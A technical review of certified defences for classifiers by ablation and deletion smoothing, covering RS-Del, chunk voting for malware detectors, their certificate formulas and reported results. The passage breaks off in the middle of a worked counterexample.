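# Ablation and deletion smoothing certificates for malware, text, point clouds and object detection

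## What smoothing by removal does and what its certificates claim

Smoothing by removal makes a machine-learning classifier provably stable against limited tampering with its input. The defender runs the classifier on many reduced versions of the input, each with most of its content deleted or hidden, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who can alter only a few parts of the input leaves most of the reduced versions, and therefore most of the votes, unchanged. The defender can then calculate from the vote counts how much alteration it would take to overturn the majority. Researchers first developed the method around 2019 for images of a fixed size, and have since adapted it to program files, text, point clouds (the sets of 3D points that a laser scanner records) and systems that locate objects in pictures.

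Malware detection illustrates what the method is for. Some malware detectors are neural networks that read the raw bytes of a file. If such a detector labels a program malicious, the attacker can copy a few hundred bytes from a harmless program, append them to the end of the file and submit it again. The malicious code runs as before, but the network's input has changed, so its answer may change too. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites several published attacks that get malware past detectors of this type.

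Testing the detector against known attacks proves little about its answer, since the next attack may be different. Huang and colleagues recall that attackers broke six of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place. Testing every possible alteration is infeasible, because Huang and colleagues estimate that changes of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector.

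A certificate avoids both difficulties. It proves that the prediction for one input stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size. The threat model states which changes the attacker may make and how many. For the program above, it might allow up to 100 inserted bytes anywhere in the file. The certified radius is the largest number of edits that a certificate covers for one input. For a whole test set, researchers report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate at a stated radius. If a detector gets 950 of 1,000 test files right, and 700 of those have a certified radius of ten bytes or more, its clean accuracy is 95% and its certified accuracy at radius ten is 70%.

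Ablation is the general term for hiding parts of an input before classification, either by replacing them with a placeholder or by leaving them out. The base classifier is the ordinary model that runs on each reduced version of the input. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier returns most often over the reduced versions. Certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as easy to fool as any other network.

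### The overlap argument

Suppose an input has 1,024 positions, and each reduced version keeps 16 chosen at random and replaces the rest with a placeholder. The base classifier labels 90% of all such versions malicious. An attacker then overwrites 10 positions with any values they choose.

Now apply the same random pick of 16 positions to the original input and to the altered one. If the pick misses all 10 altered positions, the two reduced versions are identical and the base classifier must give the same answer on both. The answers can differ only if the pick includes at least one altered position. So the share of votes for any class can move by no more than the chance of such a pick. With d positions, k kept and ρ altered, that chance is

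Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Here it comes to about 0.146. Even if every affected vote went over to the attacker's side, the 90% would fall only to about 75.4%, and the label would stand. With 31 altered positions Δ is 0.391 and a bare majority survives; with 32 it passes 0.4 and the guarantee is gone. The certified radius of this input is therefore 31.

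*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced this argument. It uses only the size of the vote and the probability that a reduced version contains an altered position, so it needs no assumption about how the base classifier works, what the attacker writes into the altered positions, or what the attacker knows about the defence. However, the base classifier has to recognise malware from 16 positions in 1,024. Keeping more positions makes its task easier but weakens the certificate. With 64 positions kept, about 48% of the reduced versions contain at least one of 10 altered positions, and a 90% vote certifies nothing at that radius.

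Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the base classifier on pictures ablated in the same way as at test time. With 5 pixels kept, the smoothed classifier was right on only 32% of the test pictures. With 45 kept, it was right on 96.7%, and the median certified radius was 8 pixels. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median radius to 4. An earlier scheme replaced the hidden pixels with random values instead of a placeholder, so the base classifier could not tell real pixels from invented ones. That scheme's median radius on the same pictures was 4, compared with 8 using the placeholder.

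### Sampling the vote, or counting it in full

The 90% in the example is a share of all possible reduced versions. There are about 6 × 10^34 ways to keep 16 positions out of 1,024, far too many to run a network on. The defender instead draws a random sample and has to allow for the chance that the share in the sample is higher than the true share.

The usual procedure comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which introduced it for a related method that adds random noise to every pixel instead of removing pixels. A small first sample is used only to guess the winning class. A larger, fresh sample then gives a lower confidence bound on that class's share of the vote. The true share falls below this bound with probability at most α, an error rate the defender sets in advance. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains,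 returning no certified answer. Otherwise the bound replaces the true share in the overlap argument.

The effect on the running example is easy to work out. Take α to be 5%. If 90 of 100 sampled versions vote malicious, the lower bound is about 0.836 and the certified radius drops from 31 to 25. If 900 of 1,000 do, the bound is about 0.883 and the radius is 30. More sampling brings the radius towards 31 and never beyond it. Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius that even a unanimous vote can reach, as Cohen and colleagues point out for their noise-based method, because a finite number of agreeing samples never proves that the true share is 100%. (For ablation there is a ceiling anyway: once 44 of the 1,024 positions have changed, more than half of the reduced versions contain an altered one.)

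The error rate α comes from the randomness in the defender's own sampling. At α = 5%, the procedure issues a false certificate for a given input at most one time in twenty, regardless of the attacker's skill. Many experiments use a much smaller rate. Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%, with 100,000 samples per input.

An attacker can make the sampled procedure abstain most of the time by lowering the true vote to just over one half, without changing the smoothed classifier's exact answer. The certificate on the original input does not rule this out, so whoever runs the detector needs a rule for files on which it abstains.

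When an input has few reduced versions, the defender can classify all of them and needs no confidence bound. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes this possible by restricting the threat model to a patch, a square of adjacent pixels such as a sticker would cover. A block of kept pixels is less likely to overlap the patch than the same number of scattered pixels. On an 8 × 8 picture with a 3 × 3 patch, the probability of overlap is 0.463 for four scattered pixels and 0.25 for a 2 × 2 block. The scheme that worked best keeps one vertical band and hides the rest, so a picture 32 pixels wide has 32 reduced versions. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of them. Switching 8 votes from the winner to a rival reduces the lead by 16, so any lead of more than 16 is safe.

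This calculation is exact and has no error rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it gave 57.6% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, where the best earlier certified defence had reached 30.3%. In return, the guarantee is narrower, since it does not hold if the attacker alters pixels in two distant places. Chunk voting for program files splits a file into pieces, takes a vote from each, and counts the margin in much the same way.

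### When the input changes length

Everything so far compares two inputs position by position. The ρ in the overlap argument is a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. This distance suits fixed-size images well but not program files, because an attacker who inserts one byte shifts every later byte by one position.

Edit distance is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. On a seven-letter string the two measures come apart at once:

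| Altered string | Hamming distance from MALWARE | Edit distance from MALWARE |
|---|---|---|
| MELWARE | 1 | 1 |
| XMALWARE | undefined, the lengths differ | 1 |
| XMALWAR | 7 | 2 |

In the last row, the attacker has put an X in front and dropped the final E to keep the length the same. These two edits shift every remaining letter. If an attacker does the same to a 1,024-byte program, the overlap argument may have to count nearly every position as altered, in which case it certifies nothing. Huang and colleagues reject Hamming distance for byte sequences because it is undefined when lengths differ and treats slightly misaligned files as if they had little in common.

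The layout of a Windows program file determines which of these edits are easy. The file begins with headers, which give the position and size of each section and the address where execution starts. One section usually holds the machine code, and others hold data, text strings or icons. The tool that builds the file rounds each section's stored length up to a multiple of a fixed size, commonly 512 bytes, so most sections end in unused filler known as slack space. A file may also continue after its last section. Windows does not load that extra content as part of the program, but the program can still read it from disk, and installers often keep their data there. An attacker can overwrite slack space without changing the file's length, and can append almost any amount of data after the last section without disturbing what comes before. Inserting bytes into the middle of the code is harder because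 it moves locations that headers and instructions refer to, and the attacker has to repair those references.

Deletion smoothing is the form of ablation that handles shifts. It deletes each element of the sequence at random with probability p_del, called the deletion rate, and closes the gaps. For example, deleting the X, the first A and the W from XMALWARE leaves MLARE, and so does deleting the same A and W from MALWARE. Closing the gaps removes all trace of the inserted X, whereas a placeholder would preserve the shift. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, about 61% of the reduced versions of the program with 100 appended bytes contain none of those bytes. Huang and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Their proof uses the longest sequence that the original and altered files share.

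### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change under permitted edits, but the prediction may be wrong. A detector that labels every file harmless has an unlimited certified radius on all of them. If the smoothed classifier already mistakes a malicious program for a harmless one, the attacker can submit it unchanged, and the wrong label may be certified. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if its prediction is both certified and correct. Even when the prediction is correct, the certificate can enforce a mistake if a permitted edit changes the true answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word around the first sentence must give both the same label.

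The size of the edit budget is also an assumption. In the malware experiments of Huang and colleagues, a deletion rate of 99.5% gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes on one dataset, and the median radius as a share of file length was about 0.06%. The file format allows an attacker to append thousands of bytes after the last section. The proof remains valid but does not cover an edit that large.

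The absence of a certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Under the overlap argument, every reduced version containing an altered position is counted as a vote for the attacker. This is pessimistic, and sampling lowers the certified number a little further. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 pixels, while the attack they tried needed a median of 31 to succeed. The true median number of pixels needed to break the classifier lies somewhere in that range, since a better attack might need fewer than 31.

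Some defences guarantee less than a fixed label. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that assign a class to each pixel of a picture. It distinguishes certified recovery, in which the prediction stays the same, from certified detection, in which the prediction may change but an alarm must then go off. The paper certifies detection for 63% of pixels against patches covering 1% of the picture, and recovery for 46% against patches half that size. Detection leaves the ordinary model's output unchanged, so it does not reduce clean accuracy, but in the paper's experiments it raised false alarms on about a fifth of the correctly classified pixels. Both kinds of certificate require an upper bound on the patch size in advance.

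### Certifying a file that may already be altered

The certificates above start from the original file, but in practice a defender has only the received file and does not know whether anyone has altered it. In *MRCert*, a study of patch attacks on image classifiers, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an argument for this situation that they credit to Yatsura and colleagues. If the attacker made at most r edits, the original is within r edits of the received file, because every edit can be undone by another. A certificate of radius r computed on the received file therefore covers the original, and the smoothed classifier gives both the same label. The defender still does not learn whether the file was altered.

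The certificate on the received file must cover the edits that would turn that file back into the original. If the attacker appended bytes, the certificate must cover deletions.

The certificate must also survive the attack, which requires a larger majority in the original vote. In the running example, the attacker's ρ alterations can lower the vote share by up to Δ, and the certificate on the received input must then allow for Δ a second time. A 90% vote certifies 31 alterations on the original but guarantees a certificate on the received version only up to 14. Between 15 and 31, the smoothed label is still correct if it was correct before, but the defender may be unable to prove it. Zhou and colleagues call an input round-trip certified when the certificate holds for it and for every permitted alteration of it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their own method reached 57.8%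 certified accuracy against patches 16 pixels wide, and 38.7% round-trip certified accuracy.

Some defences cannot certify a picture after a successful attack. PatchCURE covers parts of the picture with masks and certifies it only if the model's answers on the masked versions match its answer on the whole picture. It had a higher certified accuracy on the same unaltered photographs, 63.5%. But once a patch has fooled the model on the whole picture, the answers no longer match, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no such altered version of a certified picture can receive a certificate.

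## Deleting bytes at random and the edit-distance guarantee

RS-Del is the method with which Huang and colleagues turned deletion smoothing into a certificate for files that an attacker can lengthen, shorten or overwrite. The defender picks a deletion rate p_del, for example 99.5%, and treats every file in the same way:

1. Delete each byte with probability p_del, independently of all the others, and close the gaps. About 5,000 bytes of a 1 MB file remain, in their original order.
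2. Run the base classifier on this remnant and record its label as one vote.
3. Follow the usual sampling procedure, with 1,000 remnants to find the winning label and 4,000 fresh ones to bound its share of the vote.
4. Put the bound and the deletion rate into a formula that returns the certified radius.

The malware experiments used these sample sizes, with the error rate α set at 5%. The base classifier is also trained on remnants, because smoothing generally works poorly with a network trained only on whole inputs. The new parts are the deletion step and the proof behind the formula.

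### Why deletions also protect against insertions and substitutions

The attacker may insert, delete and substitute bytes, but the defender only needs to delete them, because the certificate requires only that the original and altered files produce nearly the same mix of shortened files. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that deletion suits this purpose because files within a given edit distance of each other can have different lengths, and deletion reduces them to shorter sequences that they share.

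The longest common subsequence of MALWARE and the altered string XMALWAR is MALWAR, the longest sequence of letters that both contain in the same order. When random deletion removes the E from the original or the X from the altered string, what remains is MALWAR, perhaps with more letters missing. Each pattern of further deletions is equally likely for both strings, so in these cases the base classifier receives the same inputs equally often and its votes split the same way.

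To quantify this, let μ be the predicted label's share of the vote on the original file. Let a be the number of bytes in the original that are missing from the common subsequence (the E above), and b the number of bytes in the altered file that are missing from it (the X).

- The deletions remove all a lost bytes from the original with probability p_del^a. Even if the label won every vote on the other remnants, it must have won at least μ − (1 − p_del^a) on these. Its share among them is therefore at least (μ − 1 + p_del^a) / p_del^a.
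- The deletions remove all b new bytes from the altered file with probability p_del^b. When they do, the remnants have the same distribution as in the first step, and the label gets the same share.
- When at least one new byte survives, the proof assumes that the label gets no votes at all.

Together these steps give

share on the altered file ≥ p_del^b · (μ − 1 + p_del^a) / p_del^a.

Huang and colleagues state the bound in terms of lengths. If the original has n bytes, the altered file has n′ and the common subsequence has m, the bound is p_del^(n′ − n) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(n − m)). This is the same expression because b − a equals n′ − n.

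Suppose μ is 90% and p_del is 99.5%, so the deletions remove 100 particular bytes with probability 0.606. If the attacker appends 100 bytes, a is 0 and b is 100, and the label keeps at least 0.606 × 0.9 = 0.545 of the vote. If the attacker removes 100 bytes, a is 100 and b is 0, and every remnant of the altered file is also a possible remnant of the original. Remnants that lack those 100 bytes make up 60.6% of the original's remnants. In the worst case, the 10% of votes that dissent all fall among them, and the label keeps (0.606 − 0.1) / 0.606 = 0.835 of the vote. If the attacker substitutes 100 bytes, both a and b are 100, because each substitution leaves one byte of each file outside the common subsequence. The label then keeps at least 0.606 × 0.835 = 0.506.

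### How loose the bound is

The standard proof for smoothed classifiers, which Cohen and colleagues used for random noise, relies on Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result about the best possible statistical test. For deletion, the proof would sort every possible remnant by how much likelier it is to come from the original file than from the altered one. The worst possible base classifier votes for the predicted label on the highest-ranked remnants until they account for the observed 90%, and for other labels on the rest. The predicted label's share of that classifier's vote on the altered file is the tightest lower bound possible without knowing more about the actual classifier.

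The sorting needs the probability of each remnant under both files, and Huang and colleagues explain in *AdaptDel* why this is intractable: many different sets of deletions can produce the same remnant. Even from MALWARE, the single letter A can be left over in two ways, because the deletions may spare either the first A or the second. For a program file, the calculation would have to cover every remnant and every altered file within the radius. (The argument does work for point clouds, where order does not matter and the edit distance depends only on the sizes of sets.)

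The common-subsequence proof needs no sorting, but it pessimistically assumes that the base classifier assigns the label to every remnant of the original that contains a lost byte and to no remnant of the altered file that contains a new one. Both assumptions can hold. If the attacker appends bytes with a value that occurs nowhere in the original, and the base classifier calls every remnant containing that value harmless, the malicious share falls to exactly p_del^b · μ, so no proof could guarantee a larger share.

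The bound is loose when the new bytes resemble the old ones. If a file consists of 1,000 zero bytes and the attacker inserts one more, every remnant is still a short run of zeros, and the distribution of its length hardly changes. No base classifier's vote can move by more than about 0.0009, while the bound allows a vote of 0.9 to fall by 0.0045. Program files usually contain most byte values many times, so an exact calculation might certify more than RS-Del. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to derive a tight certificate that is practical to compute. The more elaborate bound in *AdaptDel*, which also starts from the common subsequence, gives almost the same result when the deletion rate is fixed.

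### The radius for each kind of attacker

The certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the bound stays at or above ν, the share that the label needs to win. With two labels and no special settings, ν is one half. A substitution adds one to both a and b, whereas an insertion adds only to b and a deletion only to a, so the worst case for r edits is r substitutions. The formula for substitutions therefore covers every attacker who can substitute, including one who can also insert or delete. If the attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, the worst case is insertions alone.

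| What the attacker may do | Certified radius, rounded down | 90% vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, with or without other edits | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del | 101 | 138 |
| Insert only, or insert and delete | log(ν / μ) / log p_del | 117 | 138 |
| Delete only | log((1 − μ) / (1 − ν)) / log p_del | 321 | no limit |

The last two columns use p_del = 99.5% and ν = 1/2 and treat the vote share as known exactly. Deleting bytes is by far the weakest attack, because every remnant of the shortened file is also a possible remnant of the original. If every possible remnant of a file gets the same label, so does every remnant of any shortened version, and the certified radius is unlimited. In practice the defender has to estimate the vote share from a sample. With 4,000 unanimous votes, the lower confidence bound on that share is about 99.93%, and the certified radius against deletions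 alone is 1,297 bytes.

The insertion and deletion formulas are easy to swap. In their table of radii, Huang and colleagues put the formula that gives 117 in the row for deletions and the one that gives 321 in the row for insertions. Their proof counts the operations that turn the attacked file back into the original, so the row for deletions describes an attacker who has inserted bytes. In an appendix, however, they define the attacker's budget in the other direction, from the original to the attacked file. A defender who combined the table with this definition would wrongly conclude that 321 inserted bytes are safe. After 321 insertions the guaranteed share is only 0.18, and the base classifier that reacts to an unfamiliar byte value would give exactly that share. The problem arises only for attackers who can insert but not delete, or the reverse. The paper's main results allow all three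 operations, for which the distance is the same in both directions.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to text and lists the same formulas under the heading of the adversary's operations. The heading is correct there because the certificate starts from the received text and covers the possible originals. The same reading applies to a received program. If 90% of the votes label it harmless, the smoothed classifier would have given the same label before an attacker either appended up to 321 bytes or removed up to 117.

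### A ceiling set by the deletion rate

At a deletion rate p_del of 99.5%, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 edits. The maximum radius is log(1/2) / log p_del, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p_del). It doesn't depend on file length, so a 10 KB program and a 10 MB program have the same maximum. With 4,000 samples, a unanimous vote already certifies 137 edits, so more sampling can add at most one. The figure stays at 137 if the defender tightens α from 5% to 0.1%.

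Raising the ceiling requires deleting more bytes. A ceiling of 10,000 bytes, which is small for an attacker who can append data after the last section, requires p_del of about 99.993%. The base classifier would then have to recognise malware from about 69 bytes of a 1 MB file. If it needed at least 500 bytes, the file would have to be over 7 MB long. Longer files can in principle tolerate higher deletion rates, and *AdaptDel* uses this by varying the rate with file length.

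### Results on two collections of Windows programs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes in windows of 500. They cut files off at 2 MB, trained a separate model for each deletion rate, and adjusted the base classifier's threshold so that about 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm. They set this threshold on the test files, which slightly inflates all the reported accuracies.

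One dataset, Sleipnir2, has 13,904 test files. Its malicious programs come from the public repository VirusShare, and its harmless ones from a Windows 7 virtual machine on which the researchers had installed more than 300 software packages. The other, VTFeed, has 27,832 test files, collected over two weeks in 2020 from submissions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Files in VTFeed count as malicious if at least 40 of the 68 products flagged them and as harmless if none did, and the dataset excludes the rest. VTFeed's terms of use did not allow the researchers to put it on their computing cluster, so they tested only two deletion rates on it.

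| Deletion rate | Ceiling (bytes) | Sleipnir2 clean accuracy | Sleipnir2 median radius | VTFeed clean accuracy | VTFeed median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 98.9% | – | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 6 | 97.1% | 6 | – | – |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8% | 13 | – | – |
| 97% | 22 | 97.4% | 22 | 92.1% | 22 |
| 99% | 68 | 98.1% | 68 | 86.9% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 96.5% | 137 | – | – |
| 99.9% | 692 | 83.7% | 688 | – | – |

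The median radius is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the vote was unanimous or close to it for at least half the files, and the deletion rate almost entirely determined their radius. At a 99.5% deletion rate on Sleipnir2, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%, the paper's headline result. No model tested on VTFeed could have certified 128 bytes for any file, because the ceiling is 68 bytes even at the higher of the two deletion rates.

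Smoothing also reduces accuracy much more on VTFeed than on Sleipnir2. At a 99% deletion rate, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and 12 on VTFeed, where the error rate rises from 1.1% to 13.1%. The paper's text gives the VTFeed loss as at most 7%, but this matches only the result at the 97% deletion rate.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which files the detector gets wrong. On Sleipnir2, the unsmoothed detector missed 1.8% of malicious files and the smoothed one, at a 99.5% deletion rate, missed 6.8%. Both had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so nearly all the added errors are malicious files classified as harmless.

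It is surprising that a detector works on half a percent of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signals it uses may survive deletion, as file size and byte frequencies would, or may occur in many places, and that detection may be easy on these datasets. They did not test which signals the network relies on. Their explanation is plausible for Sleipnir2, because its harmless programs all come from one machine and its malicious ones from a separate repository, and such differences of origin can leave coarse statistical traces. In VTFeed, by contrast, both classes came through the same feed.

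By direct calculation, 1,000 remnants at a 99.9% deletion rate together cover about 63% of a file, not almost all of it as the researchers suggest, and each vote still depends on a single remnant. The median radius as a share of file length implies that a typical Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, of which about 250 survive, or half of one MalConv window. During training, the researchers always kept at least 500 bytes, so the network probably had to classify many remnants shorter than any it had trained on. This may account for part of the fall to 83.7%.

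Certifying the VTFeed test set at a 97% deletion rate took 500 hours on one graphics card, or about a minute per file, in an implementation the researchers describe as unoptimised. The unsmoothed detector took four minutes for the whole set. Generating the remnants takes most of the time. For a 1 MB file and 1,000 remnants at a 99% deletion rate, generating them took about 8.8 seconds and running MalConv on them took 0.04 seconds.

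### Deleting bytes compared with masking them

Huang and colleagues used Levine and Feizi's ablation as a baseline, replacing a fixed fraction of each file's bytes with placeholders. Its certificate rests on the overlap argument and covers substitutions only. With r substitutions, the vote can fall by at most Δ under ablation and by at most 1 − p_del^r under deletion smoothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the deletion limit is never larger than the ablation limit when both methods hide the same fraction of bytes and have the same vote. The difference is small. For the earlier input with 1,024 positions, 16 of them kept and a 90% vote, ablation certifies 31 substitutions and deletion certifies 32.

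In the experiments on Sleipnir2, deletion had higher certified accuracy than ablation at every radius for each rate tested. The two certificate formulas are too similar to explain this, so the difference must come from the base classifiers. At a 99% rate, deletion reduces a 1 MB file to about 10,000 bytes, whereas the ablated version still has a million, nearly all of them placeholders. Training on ablated files converged more slowly and to a worse result, even with a limit on the size of updates to the network's first layer, and each pass through the training data took about five times as long. MalConv detects patterns anywhere in the file, so keeping the bytes' positions seems to help little.

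The ablation bound is provably the best possible for that method. Because RS-Del did at least as well in practice, Huang and colleagues infer that the RS-Del bound is close to tight. This evidence covers only substitutions, since ablation has no certificate for insertions or deletions.

### Thresholds that favour the malicious label

So far, both labels have needed half the votes. Attackers usually want malicious programs to pass as harmless and have much less reason to do the reverse, so a large radius on harmless files is of little use. Huang and colleagues therefore let the defender lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. In the formulas above, the threshold is ν for malicious files and 1 − ν for harmless ones. If 5% of the votes suffice, an attacker must push the malicious share below 5% to escape detection. The ceiling then rises from 138 bytes to 597 for malicious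 files and falls to 10 for harmless ones.

These are the results on Sleipnir2 at a 99.5% deletion rate, with ceilings in brackets:

| Votes needed for "malicious" | Malicious files missed | Median radius, malicious | Median radius, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
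| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

The radius for malicious files grows about fourfold with almost no increase in missed malware. The false alarm rate stays at 0.5% because the researchers adjust the base classifier each time. When 1% of the votes is enough to label a file malicious, the base classifier must require strong evidence before calling a remnant malicious, or too many harmless programs would reach that 1%. This stricter setting also reduces its votes on real malware. The median radii imply that the median malicious file had a vote of at least 99% at a threshold of 5%, but about 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%. Below 1%, the lost votes outweigh the higher ceiling on the radius, and the median radius falls.

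A "harmless" verdict from such a detector comes with almost no guarantee. At the 1% threshold, the median radius for harmless files is one byte, so a defender who receives a file with this verdict cannot rule out that it was malicious before an attacker changed a few bytes. The guarantee is useful only for predicting how the detector will classify altered versions of a malicious file whose radius is known.

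### Counting edited instructions instead of bytes

The proof does not require the elements of the sequence to be bytes. Huang and colleagues also ran RS-Del on programs that the disassembler Ghidra had divided into machine instructions. Each instruction was one element, which the random step deleted or kept whole, and each byte outside the code was a separate element. The formulas are unchanged, but the radius is now measured in edited elements, so replacing an instruction of several bytes counts as one edit instead of several.

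The results are close to those for bytes. At a 99.5% deletion rate, clean accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 elements. At 99.9%, accuracy fell to 86.1% and the median radius rose to 689. Because one element may hold several bytes, a radius of the same size can cover a larger change to the code. However, the median radius at the 99.5% rate is 0.059% of the sequence length in elements, compared with 0.056% in bytes. Grouping bytes into instructions therefore shortened the typical sequence only slightly, which suggests that most elements were single bytes outside the code. The attacker's easiest option also takes no more edits than before, because each byte of a payload appended after the last section still counts separately.

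Instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, so inserting one byte can change where the disassembler places the start of the next few instructions. One edited byte could then count as several edited instructions, so a radius of 137 instructions does not guarantee protection against 137 edited bytes.

### How 128 bytes compares with detection rules

Huang and colleagues compared their radius with the number of bytes that trigger rules in YARA, a widely used tool that flags files containing byte patterns written by analysts. They ran a commercial rule set on a sample of VTFeed programs and found that in 83% of rule matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. They conclude that an attacker could evade most rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes. RS-Del can certify some files against that many edits.

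The comparison shows that edits of this size matter for detectors already in use. Evading a rule may take far fewer than 128 edits, because changing one byte can break a pattern. But the 83% is a share of matches, and a program that matches several rules stays flagged until the attacker breaks all of them. The sample also came from VTFeed, where the largest ceiling tested was 68 bytes, while the 128-byte certificates come from Sleipnir2.

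The size of a pattern limits how much an attacker must change to evade a rule that matches it. There is no such limit for an attacker facing MalConv, a neural network, who can keep adding bytes until the label changes. Of the published attacks tested against RS-Del, two that alter only file headers change a median of 17 and 58 bytes, and the others change between about 17,000 and 2 million.

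## Cutting a program into chunks and taking a vote

Most published attacks on malware detectors write their bytes in one or a few blocks, often thousands of bytes long. Random deletion protects against edits scattered anywhere in the file, but at a 99.5% deletion rate it covers at most 138 of them. Voting over chunks gives up some of that generality to cover many more edited bytes. The defender splits the file into contiguous chunks, classifies each one separately and takes the majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one block can then change only the votes of the chunks it touches. Levine and Feizi's band scheme for images works the same way.

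Two groups adapted the idea to program files in 2023. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024), first posted in March 2023, applied it to MalConv. *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) certified the vote against overwritten and appended bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificate to content inserted inside the file.

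### One label for every chunk

DRSM cuts MalConv's 2 MB input into a fixed number of equal windows, eight of 256 KB in DRSM-8 and 24 of about 85 KB in DRSM-24. Gibert and colleagues instead fix the chunk size, at between 512 and 4,096 bytes, so the number of chunks grows with the file. A 1 MB program has 2,048 chunks of 512 bytes.

To train the base classifier, Gibert and colleagues take one contiguous chunk from each training file, starting at a random position, and give it the file's label. They discard the rest of the file instead of replacing it with placeholders, so the network's input is only as long as the chunk and training takes little compute.

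The training labels are noisy because every chunk of a malicious program is labeled malicious, even one that holds only an icon or ordinary library code. The base classifier is therefore less accurate on single chunks than a network that reads the whole file, but the vote recovers most of the difference. Gibert and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the scores of individual chunks to find the malicious part of a program. The training gives limited support for this, because the labels don't show which chunks do the harm.

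At test time, the defender cuts the file into non-overlapping chunks from its first byte onward, runs the base classifier once on each chunk and counts the votes. Both groups break ties in favor of the malicious label. There are few enough chunks to classify them all, as with the bands of an image, so the defender needs no sampling and the vote never abstains. The chunks together are no longer than the file, which limits the computation. On an ordinary processor, Gibert and colleagues measured 0.054 seconds per file for the chunk vote with MalConv and 0.013 seconds for MalConv alone. With the two other networks they tested, the vote took about ten to twelve times as long as the network alone.

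Every chunk has the same weight, which Saha and colleagues count as a limitation, since a program's headers are usually more useful to a classifier than its data. Equal weighting is also a problem without any attack on the classifier. If someone hides a small malicious routine in a large legitimate installer, most chunks are harmless, and the vote may label the file harmless with a wide margin and a large certificate.

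### How many votes an overwritten block can change

Suppose the attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes and each chunk has z bytes. The block may start partway through a chunk, so it touches at most

t = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The base classifier's answer on every other chunk stays the same. Each touched chunk can switch from the winning label to the other one, which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by at most 2t. Write n_m for the number of malicious votes and n_h for the number of harmless ones. A malicious verdict is safe if

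n_m ≥ n_h + 2t.

A harmless verdict needs a lead of 2t + 1, because a tie goes to the malicious label.

For example, a 64 KB program has 128 chunks of 512 bytes. If 110 chunks vote malicious and 18 vote harmless, the verdict stays malicious with up to 46 changed chunks, which would leave a tie at 64 each. The certificate covers any overwritten block of up to 45 × 512 = 23,040 bytes, or about 35% of the file, because a block of that size can touch at most 46 chunks.

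The condition uses only the vote totals, although the defender also knows how each chunk voted. A tighter check, which neither group uses, could count the malicious votes in every run of 46 consecutive chunks. An attacker gains nothing by altering a chunk that already votes harmless, so this check would certify at least as much with almost no extra computation.

If the attacker overwrites several blocks, the defender adds up the values of t for all of them, so scattered changes are harder to certify. With 512-byte chunks, one block of 1,000 bytes counts as three chunks, while ten blocks of 100 bytes count as 20. An attacker who fills the slack space of every section overwrites one block per section. In the extreme case, the attacker changes one byte in each chunk. The formula counts two chunks for each of these bytes, but a one-byte change can affect only one, so by counting directly the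 defender can certify the 64 KB program above against changes to 46 scattered bytes. Because scattered changes are hard to certify, Saha and colleagues exclude from their threat model two attacks that rewrite instructions throughout the code.

### Appended content, and a margin that is one vote short

Appending bytes leaves the existing chunks alone, except perhaps the last one, which may be only partly full. The new chunks add votes for the attacker's label without taking any from the other side. Each one costs the lead one vote instead of two. Gibert and colleagues therefore require only half the lead that they require for an overwritten block. Their second theorem certifies a malicious verdict against p added bytes if

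n_m ≥ n_h + ⌈p/z⌉ + 1.

A small case, which is not in the paper, contradicts this. Take chunks of 100 bytes and a section of 150 bytes. The section makes two chunks, the second one half full and completed with zeros, and both vote malicious. The attacker now adds 100 bytes at the end of the section. The theorem requires a lead of two, and the vote of 2 to 0 meets it exactly. After the change, the section has 250 bytes and makes three chunks:

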